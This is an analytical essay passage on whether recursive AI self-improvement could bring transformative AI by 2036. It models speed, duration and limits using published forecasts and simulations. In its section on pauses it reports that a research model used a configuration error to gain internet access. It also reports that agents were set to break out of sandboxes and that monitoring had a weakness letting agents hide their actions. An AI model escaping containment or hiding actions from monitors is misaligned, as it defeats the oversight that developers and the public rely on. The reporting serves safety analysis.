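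The doubling at Anthropic could be a temporary spurt, which can look exactly like the start of a sustained acceleration while it lasts. Progress would keep going if AI got better at whichever part of the work was slowing the rest down. A series of spurts, each in a different part of the work, could then add up to years of fast growth. Tracking which kinds of research AI speeds up is therefore more informative than tracking the average speedup.

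Data may well be the part that lags. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining text seems to give a one-time boost. Developers can more easily make additional data for later stages of training, for instance by building environments in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score, and AI could help build them. Other researchers have argued that most algorithmic progress consists of getting more out of existing data, in which case data is less likely to run short.

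There is also a theoretical argument that data sets a limit. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a result by Hector Zenil that a language model training on its own output cannot improve without bound unless it receives a continuing signal from outside or builds explicit symbolic models of the world. This is a serious problem for a model that trains only on its own output, but much less of one for the loop in this argument, because automated researchers run experiments, whose results are a signal from outside. Experiments provide plenty of signal on questions such as whether a new method trains faster, but on tasks that nobody can score quickly, automated researchers have as little signal as people do.

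### How much better software could get

On a fixed stock of chips, even a well-balanced self-improvement loop eventually runs out of software improvements. No program could make a pocket calculator perform like a top scientist. The question is how far the limit lies above the abilities of the first automated researchers.

Davidson and Houlden start by estimating how much more efficient AI training would have to become to match human learning. They assume that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. They also assume that a developer needs 10²⁸ operations to train the first fully automated researchers, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest laboratory could manage by the end of the decade. Training would then have to become 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for error in both figures, they put the gap at two to six orders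 of magnitude (factors of ten).

Human learning has room for improvement too. Davidson and Houlden list the ways in which a learner could do better and guess how much each is worth:

| Improvement over human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data than a person takes in during a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
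| No biological limits on how signals travel and connections change | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the differences that make some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Copies that share thoughts directly instead of talking | 3 to 10 |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 90 trillion, or roughly four to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of that range was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the top to ten orders. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of six to 16 orders.

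Davidson and Houlden say this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. The largest item in the table comes from a rule that a language model should train on about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, and they count one piece of data per second of life, or about a billion, so by this rule people train on far too little data. But the brain may follow a very different rule, and a second of sight and sound could count as far more than one piece of data. Without this item, the range above human learning is roughly three to nine orders of magnitude.

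The historical record is a reason for caution about estimates of the remaining room for growth. Davidson and Houlden found one case, GPT-2, in which training efficiency rose a hundredfold in three years, and no gain much larger than that over any period. The gain mentioned above was 700-fold over seven years. Even the lowest estimate, a factor of a million, is far larger than either gain. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

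Forethought replies to this sort of doubt that there is no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above the human level. People are presumably not the most intelligent creatures possible, only the first on Earth to become intelligent enough for science. This is a good argument against a ceiling at exactly the human level, but it doesn't show that today's methods can get far beyond it. Ord notes that progress could stall well short of any ultimate limit if neural networks have a lower ceiling than other designs, if the training data lack some kinds of knowledge, or if the AI that starts the loop has certain weaknesses.

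Davidson and Houlden use the recent growth in effective compute, about tenfold a year, to convert their range from orders of magnitude into six to 16 years of progress at the ordinary pace. They treat every value in the range as equally likely, which implies a 40% chance that software improvements alone would supply less than ten years of progress. If TAI is ten years away at the ordinary pace when the loop begins, software improvements could therefore run out before TAI arrives, and more chips would have to make up the difference.

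Acceleration would end much earlier. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. With their median values, r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, so r drops below one after a sixth of that distance, or a little under two orders of magnitude. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last, although more than nine orders of magnitude of improvement remain possible. Davidson and Houlden warn that a steady fall in r is a very specific assumption that could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

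### Chips, power and money

The stock of chips can grow while the software loop runs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, divides the recent growth of effective compute into three parts. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by a little over eleven each year, which the report rounds down to ten.

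Their figures can be used to estimate how much ordinary progress would slow if an input stopped growing. Suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold, and progress would slow to 62% of its present pace. If computing power stopped growing, leaving only better algorithms, progress would slow to 45% of its present pace. The 45% is probably too high, since some algorithmic improvements need more computing power to take effect.

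In the first section's example, TAI arrived in mid-2034 because the last four years' worth of progress came at the ordinary pace. If that progress came at 62% of the ordinary pace, TAI would arrive at the end of 2036, and at 45%, in 2039.

The supply of computing capacity has kept up so far. Worldwide AI capacity doubles every seven months, according to a 2026 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But data centres are becoming harder to build in the United States. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Developers can sometimes build elsewhere, so the cancellations are evidence of an obstacle rather than a hard limit, but they do suggest that power and building permits could run short before chips do.

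Money sets a firmer limit. If investment grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years, it would end up about 9,500 times as large. Even starting from $10 billion a year, it would reach $95 trillion a year, most of what the world economy produces today. Investment therefore has to stop growing at the recent rate well before ten years are up, unless AI makes the economy much larger.

Indirect recursive improvement, in which revenue from AI funds further development, could in principle sustain the growth. This loop is already running for a single company, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. But most of the money still comes from investors, so funding depends on their expectations and could fall quickly if progress disappointed them, even while revenue was rising.

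The economy as a whole shows little sign yet of the same loop. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three. Growth of that size pays for very few additional chips, and much more would be needed to sustain the rise in investment, which Genewein and colleagues put at 150% a year.

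The loops that run through hardware are also slow. Ord distinguishes better chip designs for existing factories from new tools and processes for making chips. A new design doesn't need a new factory, but the chips still have to be made and installed before they can speed up research, so each cycle takes longer than a change in software. New production methods take longest. Ord puts the loop at decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

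If automated researchers start work in mid-2028, eight and a half years remain until the end of 2036. That is enough time for about 50 software generations of two months each and several generations of chip design. Even one turn of the production loop may take longer than that, unless AI greatly shortens it. On a short timeline, hardware would therefore contribute mainly through chips that factories already know how to make, for as long as companies can afford to keep buying more of them.

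Genewein and colleagues think the recent pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of this decade, but that AI might equally reach the limits of its present methods by then. They note that in finite systems, obstacles usually bend fast growth into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes vertical, and that nobody knows when they would start to slow automated AI research. If the funding squeeze comes around 2030 whatever AI companies do, it works like the fixed end date in the first section and makes an early start more valuable.

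### Deciding to slow down

People could also stop the growth while software, chips and money still allowed it to continue. All the models above leave this out. Davidson and Houlden, for instance, assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system, check its safety or assess the legal risks.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and blocked internet access. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted less than a month, which is under 1% of a ten-year window.

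A pause delays TAI by the length of the pause, however fast the loop is running. If the loop is running at ten times the ordinary pace, a month's pause loses ten months of ordinary progress, but the loop produces that much in a month once it resumes. In the first section's example, TAI arrives two and a half years before the limit, so it would take 30 month-long pauses for the timeline to stop being short. The true delay may be shorter than the pause, because chip factories keep working and researchers can keep planning.

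Later pauses could be longer, because more capable agents will presumably be harder to contain. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes. A company that takes a few weeks to repair its defences now might need many months after full automation, and competitors who keep training would make such a long pause harder to sustain.

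Several proposals would slow the loop without stopping it. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability gains, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some approaches to recursive improvement. Forethought suggests that companies commit to keeping software progress below a threshold, such as five times the recent pace, until they have specific precautions in place. Eth and Davidson imagine a less deliberate slowdown, in which people impose restrictions whenever progress frightens them and lift the restrictions when it seems slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

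A speed limit would have to be quite strict to rule out a short timeline. If TAI is ten years away at the ordinary pace in mid-2028, and total progress can go no faster than five times that pace, TAI still arrives in mid-2030. With a limit of twice the ordinary pace, it arrives in mid-2033. Only a limit below about 1.2 times would push it beyond 2036. A limit of five times would matter a great deal for safety, because it would leave two years to respond instead of a few months, but it would hardly affect the answer to Qureshi's question.

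Governments could impose something stricter. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the Trump administration's reactions to Claude Mythos, after an earlier hands-off approach, were a reason to take political barriers more seriously. But reacting to one model is much less than passing a law that holds back the whole field. Restrictions in one country would slow the loop only while no developer elsewhere was close behind. Political opposition seems more likely to work indirectly, by making data centres harder to build and delaying revenue from new models.

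### Growth only has to last until TAI

Proponents can accept nearly all of these limits, since they don't need growth to last for ever. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes "recursively" self-improving systems from "unboundedly" self-improving ones, and many of the impossibility arguments apply only to the second kind. For example, the survey includes a result that a system that revises itself a finite number of times can never solve a fundamentally harder class of problems than computers like it already could, but the definition of TAI doesn't require it to.

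Ord, who argues that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than economists' models suggest, makes much the same point. If recursive improvement made everything happen ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. A loop that began ten years short of TAI at the normal pace would then need to last only one year.

The fast growth may not have to last until TAI, because ordinary progress can cover the remaining distance. The table gives the shortest period of fast growth that brings TAI by the end of 2036 if the loop begins in mid-2028 and progress returns to its ordinary pace when that period ends.

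| Distance at the start | Twice the ordinary pace | 3 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18 months | 9 months | 4½ months | 2 months |
| 15 years | 6½ years | 3¼ years | 20 months | 9 months |
| 20 years | Too slow at any length | 5¾ years | 3 years | 15 months |

Most of the limits in this section would leave enough time for the top row. Nine months at triple pace would produce a little over two years' worth of progress, and Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate of how much software can still improve is six years' worth. The bottom row is much more demanding, because three years at five times the ordinary pace would produce more than 14 years' worth of progress. That is close to the top of their range, and r would probably have fallen a long way by then. Supplies of chips and money would also have to last into the 2030s to provide whatever progress software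 could not.

A much lower ceiling would prevent short timelines even in the easiest case. If Erdil and Barnett are right that a software explosion would end after one order of magnitude of improvement, the loop would add about one year's worth of progress and bring TAI forward by less than a year. If TAI were otherwise ten years away in mid-2028, it would arrive no earlier than the second half of 2037, unless growth in computing also sped up.

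## Combining the four answers into a date

The four answers combine into a date only if they describe the same loop. A forecaster has to choose one test for onset, measure the distance from the day AI passes that test, and express speed and distance relative to the same pace. The illustrative cases below use full automation of AI research as the test and today's pace as the unit.

| Case | Onset | Distance at onset | Pace during the loop | Length of the loop | TAI arrives |
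|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and modest | Mid-2028 | 10 years | 2× | Until TAI | Mid-2033 |
| Late and modest | Start of 2033 | 10 years | 2× | Until TAI | Start of 2038 |
| Late and fast | Start of 2033 | 10 years | 5× | Until TAI | Start of 2035 |
| Early and distant | Mid-2028 | 20 years | 3× | Until TAI | Early 2035 |
| Early, distant and brief | Mid-2028 | 20 years | 5× | 2 years | Mid-2040 |

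A doubled pace is enough for a short timeline in the first case, but in the second, TAI arrives a year after the end-of-2036 cutoff.

The late start is only part of the reason, because the second case also assumes that TAI is harder to reach. Without a loop, TAI would arrive in mid-2038 in the first case and at the start of 2043 in the second. If only the onset moves to 2033, ordinary progress before then cuts the distance from ten years to five and a half. At twice the pace, TAI arrives in autumn 2035, which is still a short timeline.

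It is therefore safer to fix the date when TAI would arrive without the loop (the no-loop date) and let the distance shrink as the onset moves later.

### What a sceptic has to change

Three of the five cases are short timelines. To refute one of them, a sceptic has to change one of the four answers beyond the value shown here and keep the other three the same.

| Case | Onset later than | Distance longer than | Pace below | Loop shorter than |
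|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and modest | Start of 2032 | 17 years | 1.2× | 18 months |
| Late and fast | Start of 2035 | 20 years | 2.5× | 18 months |
| Early and distant | Spring 2030 | 25½ years | 2.4× | 5¾ years |

Arguments about speed do little to weaken the early and modest case, because it requires the loop to add less than a fifth to today's pace. A sceptic would do better to argue that the loop will end within 18 months or that TAI is more than 17 years away. Arguing for a later onset is harder than it appears from the table, which keeps the distance at ten years however late the loop starts. If the no-loop date is instead fixed at mid-2038, the loop could start as late as mid-2035 and still bring TAI by the end of 2036.

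Duration is the least plausible part of the early and distant case, because almost six years at triple pace add up to more than 17 years' worth of progress, probably more than software alone could supply.

### Putting a range on each answer

Nobody knows any of the four answers well enough to rely on a single case, so a forecaster can instead put a range on each answer, calculate the arrival date for many combinations, and count how many of the dates fall before the end of 2036. A computer can draw thousands of combinations, but two values for each answer are enough to show how the method works.

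Suppose a forecaster thinks the loop is equally likely to start in mid-2028 or at the start of 2034, and that the no-loop date is equally likely to be mid-2040 or mid-2050. The forecaster also gives equal chances to the loop running at two or five times today's pace, and to it lasting at most one year or at most five. These four pairs of values make sixteen combinations.

| Onset and no-loop date | 2× for 1 year | 2× for 5 years | 5× for 1 year | 5× for 5 years |
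|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028, mid-2040 | Mid-2039 | **Mid-2035** | **Mid-2036** | **Late 2030** |
| Mid-2028, mid-2050 | Mid-2049 | Mid-2045 | Mid-2046 | **Late 2032** |
| Start of 2034, mid-2040 | Mid-2039 | Spring 2037 | **Mid-2036** | **Spring 2035** |
| Start of 2034, mid-2050 | Mid-2049 | Mid-2045 | Mid-2046 | Spring 2037 |

TAI arrives in time in the six bolded combinations, so this forecaster should give a short timeline a 38% chance. Someone who thinks the loop may never start can add cases in which TAI arrives on the no-loop date.

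A short timeline doesn't need all four answers to be favourable, because a fast loop can make up for a late start and a short distance can make up for a short loop. Multiplying together the chances that each answer is favourable is a common mistake, and it gives too low a figure. Here each chance is one half, so the product is one in sixteen, or 6%, while the correct figure is six times as high. Muehlhauser (2012) warns that a story with many steps can be improbable even when every step is probable, but that applies to stories in which every step has to happen.

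Multiplication also gives the wrong probability when the answers depend on one another. High returns to research would make the loop both faster and longer, while a low ceiling on software would make a fast loop shorter, because it would reach the ceiling sooner. In the second row of the table, TAI arrives in time only if the loop is both fast and long. The chance of that is 25% if speed and duration are independent, 50% if fast loops are always long, and zero if fast loops are always short.

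In the first row, the same two assumptions have the opposite effect. If fast loops always last, the chance of success falls from 75% to 50%, and if they always burn out, it rises to 100%. With a short distance, either speed or duration is enough, so success is most likely when every case has at least one of them. The effects cancel over the whole table here, but they won't in general.

The result can also change a lot when one input changes slightly. If the late onset moves from the start of 2034 to the start of 2033, two more combinations succeed and the chance rises from 38% to 50%. Qureshi tried to add a quantitative model to her report but left it out, telling a reader that her first attempt was "wildly sensitive to small changes" in its parameters. Publishing the result along with the inputs it was sensitive to would have been useful, since those inputs are where better evidence would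 matter most.

### Qureshi's reply to sceptics

In her report for Convergence Analysis, Qureshi argues that if the loop starts within the next few years, it is hard to deny that TAI would arrive by 2035. She accepts that the sceptics' arguments cast doubt on long periods of exponential growth, but many proponents already allow for bottlenecks and diminishing returns in their models and still expect short timelines. She also thinks a one-time increase in the pace of progress might be enough, or even a loop that only maintains today's pace after growth in computing slows.

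Three of her seven scenarios for short timelines involve direct recursive improvement:

- In New Spark, computing stops driving progress, and the loop is just strong enough to keep progress at its present pace. TAI has to be fairly close already.
- In New Engine, computing also gets stuck, but the loop is strong enough to speed progress up.
- In Dual Engine, computing keeps growing as before and the loop adds to it.

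Qureshi doesn't put numbers on these scenarios, but earlier figures allow a rough test. Better algorithms supply about 45% of today's progress, and in the middle case for the first speed-up, automated researchers improve algorithms 3.5 times as fast as today. Overall progress then runs at about 1.6 times today's pace (3.5 × 0.45) if computing contributes nothing, or about 2.1 times if computing still contributes its usual 55%. The dates below assume that the loop starts in mid-2028 and lasts until TAI.

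| Distance in mid-2028 | New Spark (1×) | New Engine (1.6×) | Dual Engine (2.1×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Mid-2036 | Mid-2033 | Spring 2032 |
| 10 years | Mid-2038 | Autumn 2034 | Spring 2033 |
| 15 years | Mid-2043 | Late 2037 | Summer 2035 |
| 20 years | Mid-2048 | Start of 2041 | Around the end of 2037 |

Her claim is well supported if TAI is up to ten years away, because a moderate speed-up then brings TAI before 2035 even if computing contributes nothing, and progress does not have to accelerate. At fifteen years, the claim depends on whether computing keeps growing. At twenty, a moderate speed-up is too slow either way.

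The weakest version of the claim is that keeping up today's pace may be enough, which is true only if today's pace would bring TAI by 2036. In New Spark, the loop keeps a slowdown from lengthening a short timeline, but it gives people who already expected TAI in the 2040s no reason to expect it sooner.

New Engine also requires large improvements in software. If TAI is ten years away, better software has to supply all ten years' worth of progress, and Davidson and Houlden estimate a 40% chance that software improvements would run out first.

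Qureshi leaves sceptics two replies, that the loop will start late and that TAI is very far away. A late start delays TAI more in her first two scenarios than in the cases above, because progress has already slowed by the time the loop begins. Suppose computing gets stuck in mid-2028 with TAI ten years away, and the loop starts three years later. In those three years, ordinary research on algorithms covers less than a year and a half of the distance. In New Engine, TAI then arrives at the end of 2036 instead of in autumn 2034.

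She also argues that having several plausible routes to TAI should raise one's confidence in a short timeline. A reader asked whether seven plausible scenarios together make a short timeline likely. They raise the probability less than seven independent scenarios would, because a single fact could rule out most of them. If TAI turns out to need thirty years of progress at today's pace, it will not arrive by 2036 through scaling alone, through New Spark, or through a moderate version of either of the other two. Having several routes helps more if there is a particular bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or chips, than if the distance to TAI is long.

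### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden offer the most complete published estimate of speed and duration together. Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They hold computing fixed from then on and assume an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and experiments.

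For each run, the simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speed-up in software progress, compared with 2020–24 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for software to improve, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Times the pace of research doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

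In 57% of runs, the loop compressed at least three years of overall AI progress into one year or less, and in 18% it compressed at least ten years. It compressed the same amounts into four months or less in 41% and 12% of runs. Davidson and Houlden ask readers to take only the first digit of each figure seriously. They conclude that progress over a year could easily average more than three times its recent pace and might exceed ten times, but would not reach thirty without a major change in how AI works.

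The paper assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and has supplied half of all progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress at that rate. With every input at its median, the first doubling takes about eleven days, and software doubles about 26 times in the first year. That equals six and a half years of software progress at the earlier rate, or a little over three years of overall progress.

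The second year brings only about five more doublings, compared with four at the ordinary pace. By the third year, software is improving more slowly than it did before automation because it is nearing its assumed limit. In the first section's formula, the median run has a speed of a little over three and a duration of about one year, which saves just over two years. If TAI were ten years away in mid-2028, it would arrive in spring 2036, provided new chips or new methods restored the ordinary pace after the first year. Continued growth in computing during that year would save about another six months.

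Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the simulation can't correct for poor inputs. For the first speed-up, they drew partly on a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the effect on overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. They know of no good evidence for the input on parallel labour, and the estimate of how much software can improve is also largely guesswork.

The median for r depends heavily on such judgements. Davidson and Houlden, like Eth and Davidson, start from 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main phase of training. They then lower it to 1.7 because computing power is fixed, and to 1.2 because returns worsen as software improves.

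Without the doubling, the same chain gives an r of about 0.6, and progress slows from the start. The doubling is based on small experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. None of this evidence comes from automated researchers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for three areas of AI software, and its estimates also fall on both sides of one.

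The results also depend on the limits of the input ranges. An explosion can fizzle out early in the simulation, because progress slows from the start whenever r is below one. But every run puts the ceiling on software at least six factors of ten away, which excludes a ceiling only one or two away, and no run puts it far above sixteen. The true uncertainty is wider in both directions than the published percentages suggest, and 57% is best read as the result of one reasonable set of guesses.

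Another common mistake is to change definitions midway, which this simulation makes easy. The speed-up of 8 applies to a company with 900 times its former research labour. A company whose AI only just passes the equal-cost test might be able to afford copies equal to five times its staff. That would make software progress about 1.6 times as fast (5^0.3) under the simulation's rule for parallel labour. A forecaster who combines the date of the equal-cost test with the speed-up of 8 therefore starts the loop at five times the right speed.

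### A loop too weak to sustain itself

Burtsev (2026) models the loop differently in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. In his model, a loop can bring TAI forward without ever becoming self-sustaining, and a self-sustaining loop may still be too slow for a short timeline.

His model resembles an epidemic. Just as each infected person passes a disease on to a certain number of others, each gain in AI's research ability causes a certain amount of further gain in the next generation of systems. He calls that amount the reproduction number:

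reproduction number = share of the gain that gets through × gain in research productivity ÷ rate at which research gets harder

Gains grow from one generation to the next if the reproduction number is above one, and die away if it is below one. The model includes the "share that gets through" because an AI system's ideas help its successor only if somebody tests them and builds them in. In this model, more researchers or more computing speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress is not evidence that a loop sustains itself.

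Burtsev measures AI capability on a scale from 0, today's AI, to 1, the limit of the present approach. He puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. In his model, research gets steadily harder as AI approaches 1. He sets the ordinary pace so that AGI would take 24 years from 2026 without feedback, then varies the strength of the feedback. The starting reproduction numbers below follow from his formula, and the average speed is 24 years divided by the time to AGI.

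| Feedback | Reproduction number at the start | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Average speed up to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 1 |
| Weak, never self-sustaining | 0.13 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
| Briefly self-sustaining | 0.75 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 1.9 |
| Strong | 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.9 |
| Very strong | 3.75 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

In the weak case, feedback brings AGI forward by about 2.7 years and superintelligence by 22. The effect on superintelligence is larger because the feedback has more time to build up. In the third case, the reproduction number rises above one as more of AI's work gets through, then falls back below one well before AGI. This temporary rise almost halves the time to AGI, but AGI still doesn't arrive until around 2039.

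Both cases that reach AGI by the end of 2036 start, in 2026, with a reproduction number above one. Cunningham and colleagues, whose condition for a self-sustaining loop is closely related, estimated a strength of nearly 0.6 and thought even that was probably too high. With that estimate, Burtsev's model would give a date somewhat after 2039. The date could be earlier if improvements spread between companies. In his three scenarios with several competing developers, the first developer to reach AGI does so in 9 to 10.4 years, around 2035 or 2036, although none starts with a reproduction number above one.

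Burtsev presents these as demonstrations rather than forecasts, since nobody has measured the strength of the feedback or how quickly research gets harder. The 24 years deserve particular caution because he chose them to match a panel's median date for AGI of 2050, and the panel's experts were forecasting a world in which AI already helps with research. If they allowed for that help, the baseline already includes some of the speed-up that the model then adds. This double counting is probably the easiest mistake to make in this exercise, because published forecasts rarely separate out AI's contribution.

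The baseline matters as much as the feedback. If AGI without feedback were 12 years away instead of 24, the times to AGI would roughly halve. AGI would then arrive in 2032 or 2033 with the briefly self-sustaining loop, and around the end of 2036 even with the weak one.

### What published forecasts imply

The earliest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Before that update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

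They call an AI researcher superhuman, roughly, if a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a little easier than full automation, because people might still add something to what the AI can do. But it is a much stricter test than the automated coder, and the new forecast puts it earlier than the group's August dates for the coder.

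They changed their minds because METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly due to AI. They calculate that this puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The finding is weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to do research alone, and the 2027 date will lose much of its support if the doubling turns out to be a one-time jump. They also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

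If they are right about onset, modest assumptions about speed, duration and distance are enough for TAI to arrive by the end of 2036. That date is nine years after the end of 2027. If progress ran at twice today's pace for those nine years, TAI would arrive later only if it were more than 18 years away at today's pace.

Their record is a reason to treat any single date with caution. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing errors critics had found in the original model moved one median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In December 2025, a new version of the model gave May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The following April, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for AI that matches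 top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. These moves mostly reflect new evidence and corrected mistakes, as they should, but anyone who had planned around one of the medians would have had to change the plan more than once, by years.

Other forecasters give dates for the end point without stating the four answers, but their dates still limit what those answers can be. The table shows how far away the end point would have to be in mid-2028, measured at today's pace of progress, if full automation arrives at that time and the loop lasts until the forecast date.

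| Forecast | Median | Distance if the loop runs at 2× | Distance if it runs at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | 8½ years | 21 years |
| Toby Ord, TAI | 2038 | 20 years | 50 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, AGI | 2050 | 44 years | 110 years |

The Metaculus date is from the forecasting site's list of AGI questions in July 2026. It implies a distance close to the one in the early and modest case, so it does not depend on an intelligence explosion. The same list gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI". The two dates differ by more than four years, which is a good indication of how much of the disagreement about dates comes from definitions.

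Ord's date is compatible with an early onset if he thinks the distance to TAI is large. That would fit his argument about tasks that are hard to check and his view that new ideas may be needed as well as more computing. He doubts that self-improvement will cause an explosion, but he takes the possibility seriously. Because his range of dates is wide, he gives a short timeline a substantial chance even though his median falls just outside it.

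The expert panel's date is much harder to reconcile with full automation in 2028. Even if automation only doubled the pace of progress, AGI would have to be 44 years away at today's pace. More likely, most of the panel expects a later onset, a weaker loop, or both. Burtsev reports that the 205 experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, assuming that it arrives before 2100, so even a panel member who expected AGI on the early side of that range would not have predicted it by 2036.

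Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that transformed science and engineering but was still a mediocre therapist or chief executive would meet Qureshi's definition of TAI but not the panel's definition of AGI. An expert could therefore expect AGI in 2050 and TAI a decade or more earlier without contradiction. The panel's median is still evidence against short timelines, but weaker evidence than the fourteen-year gap between 2036 and 2050 suggests.
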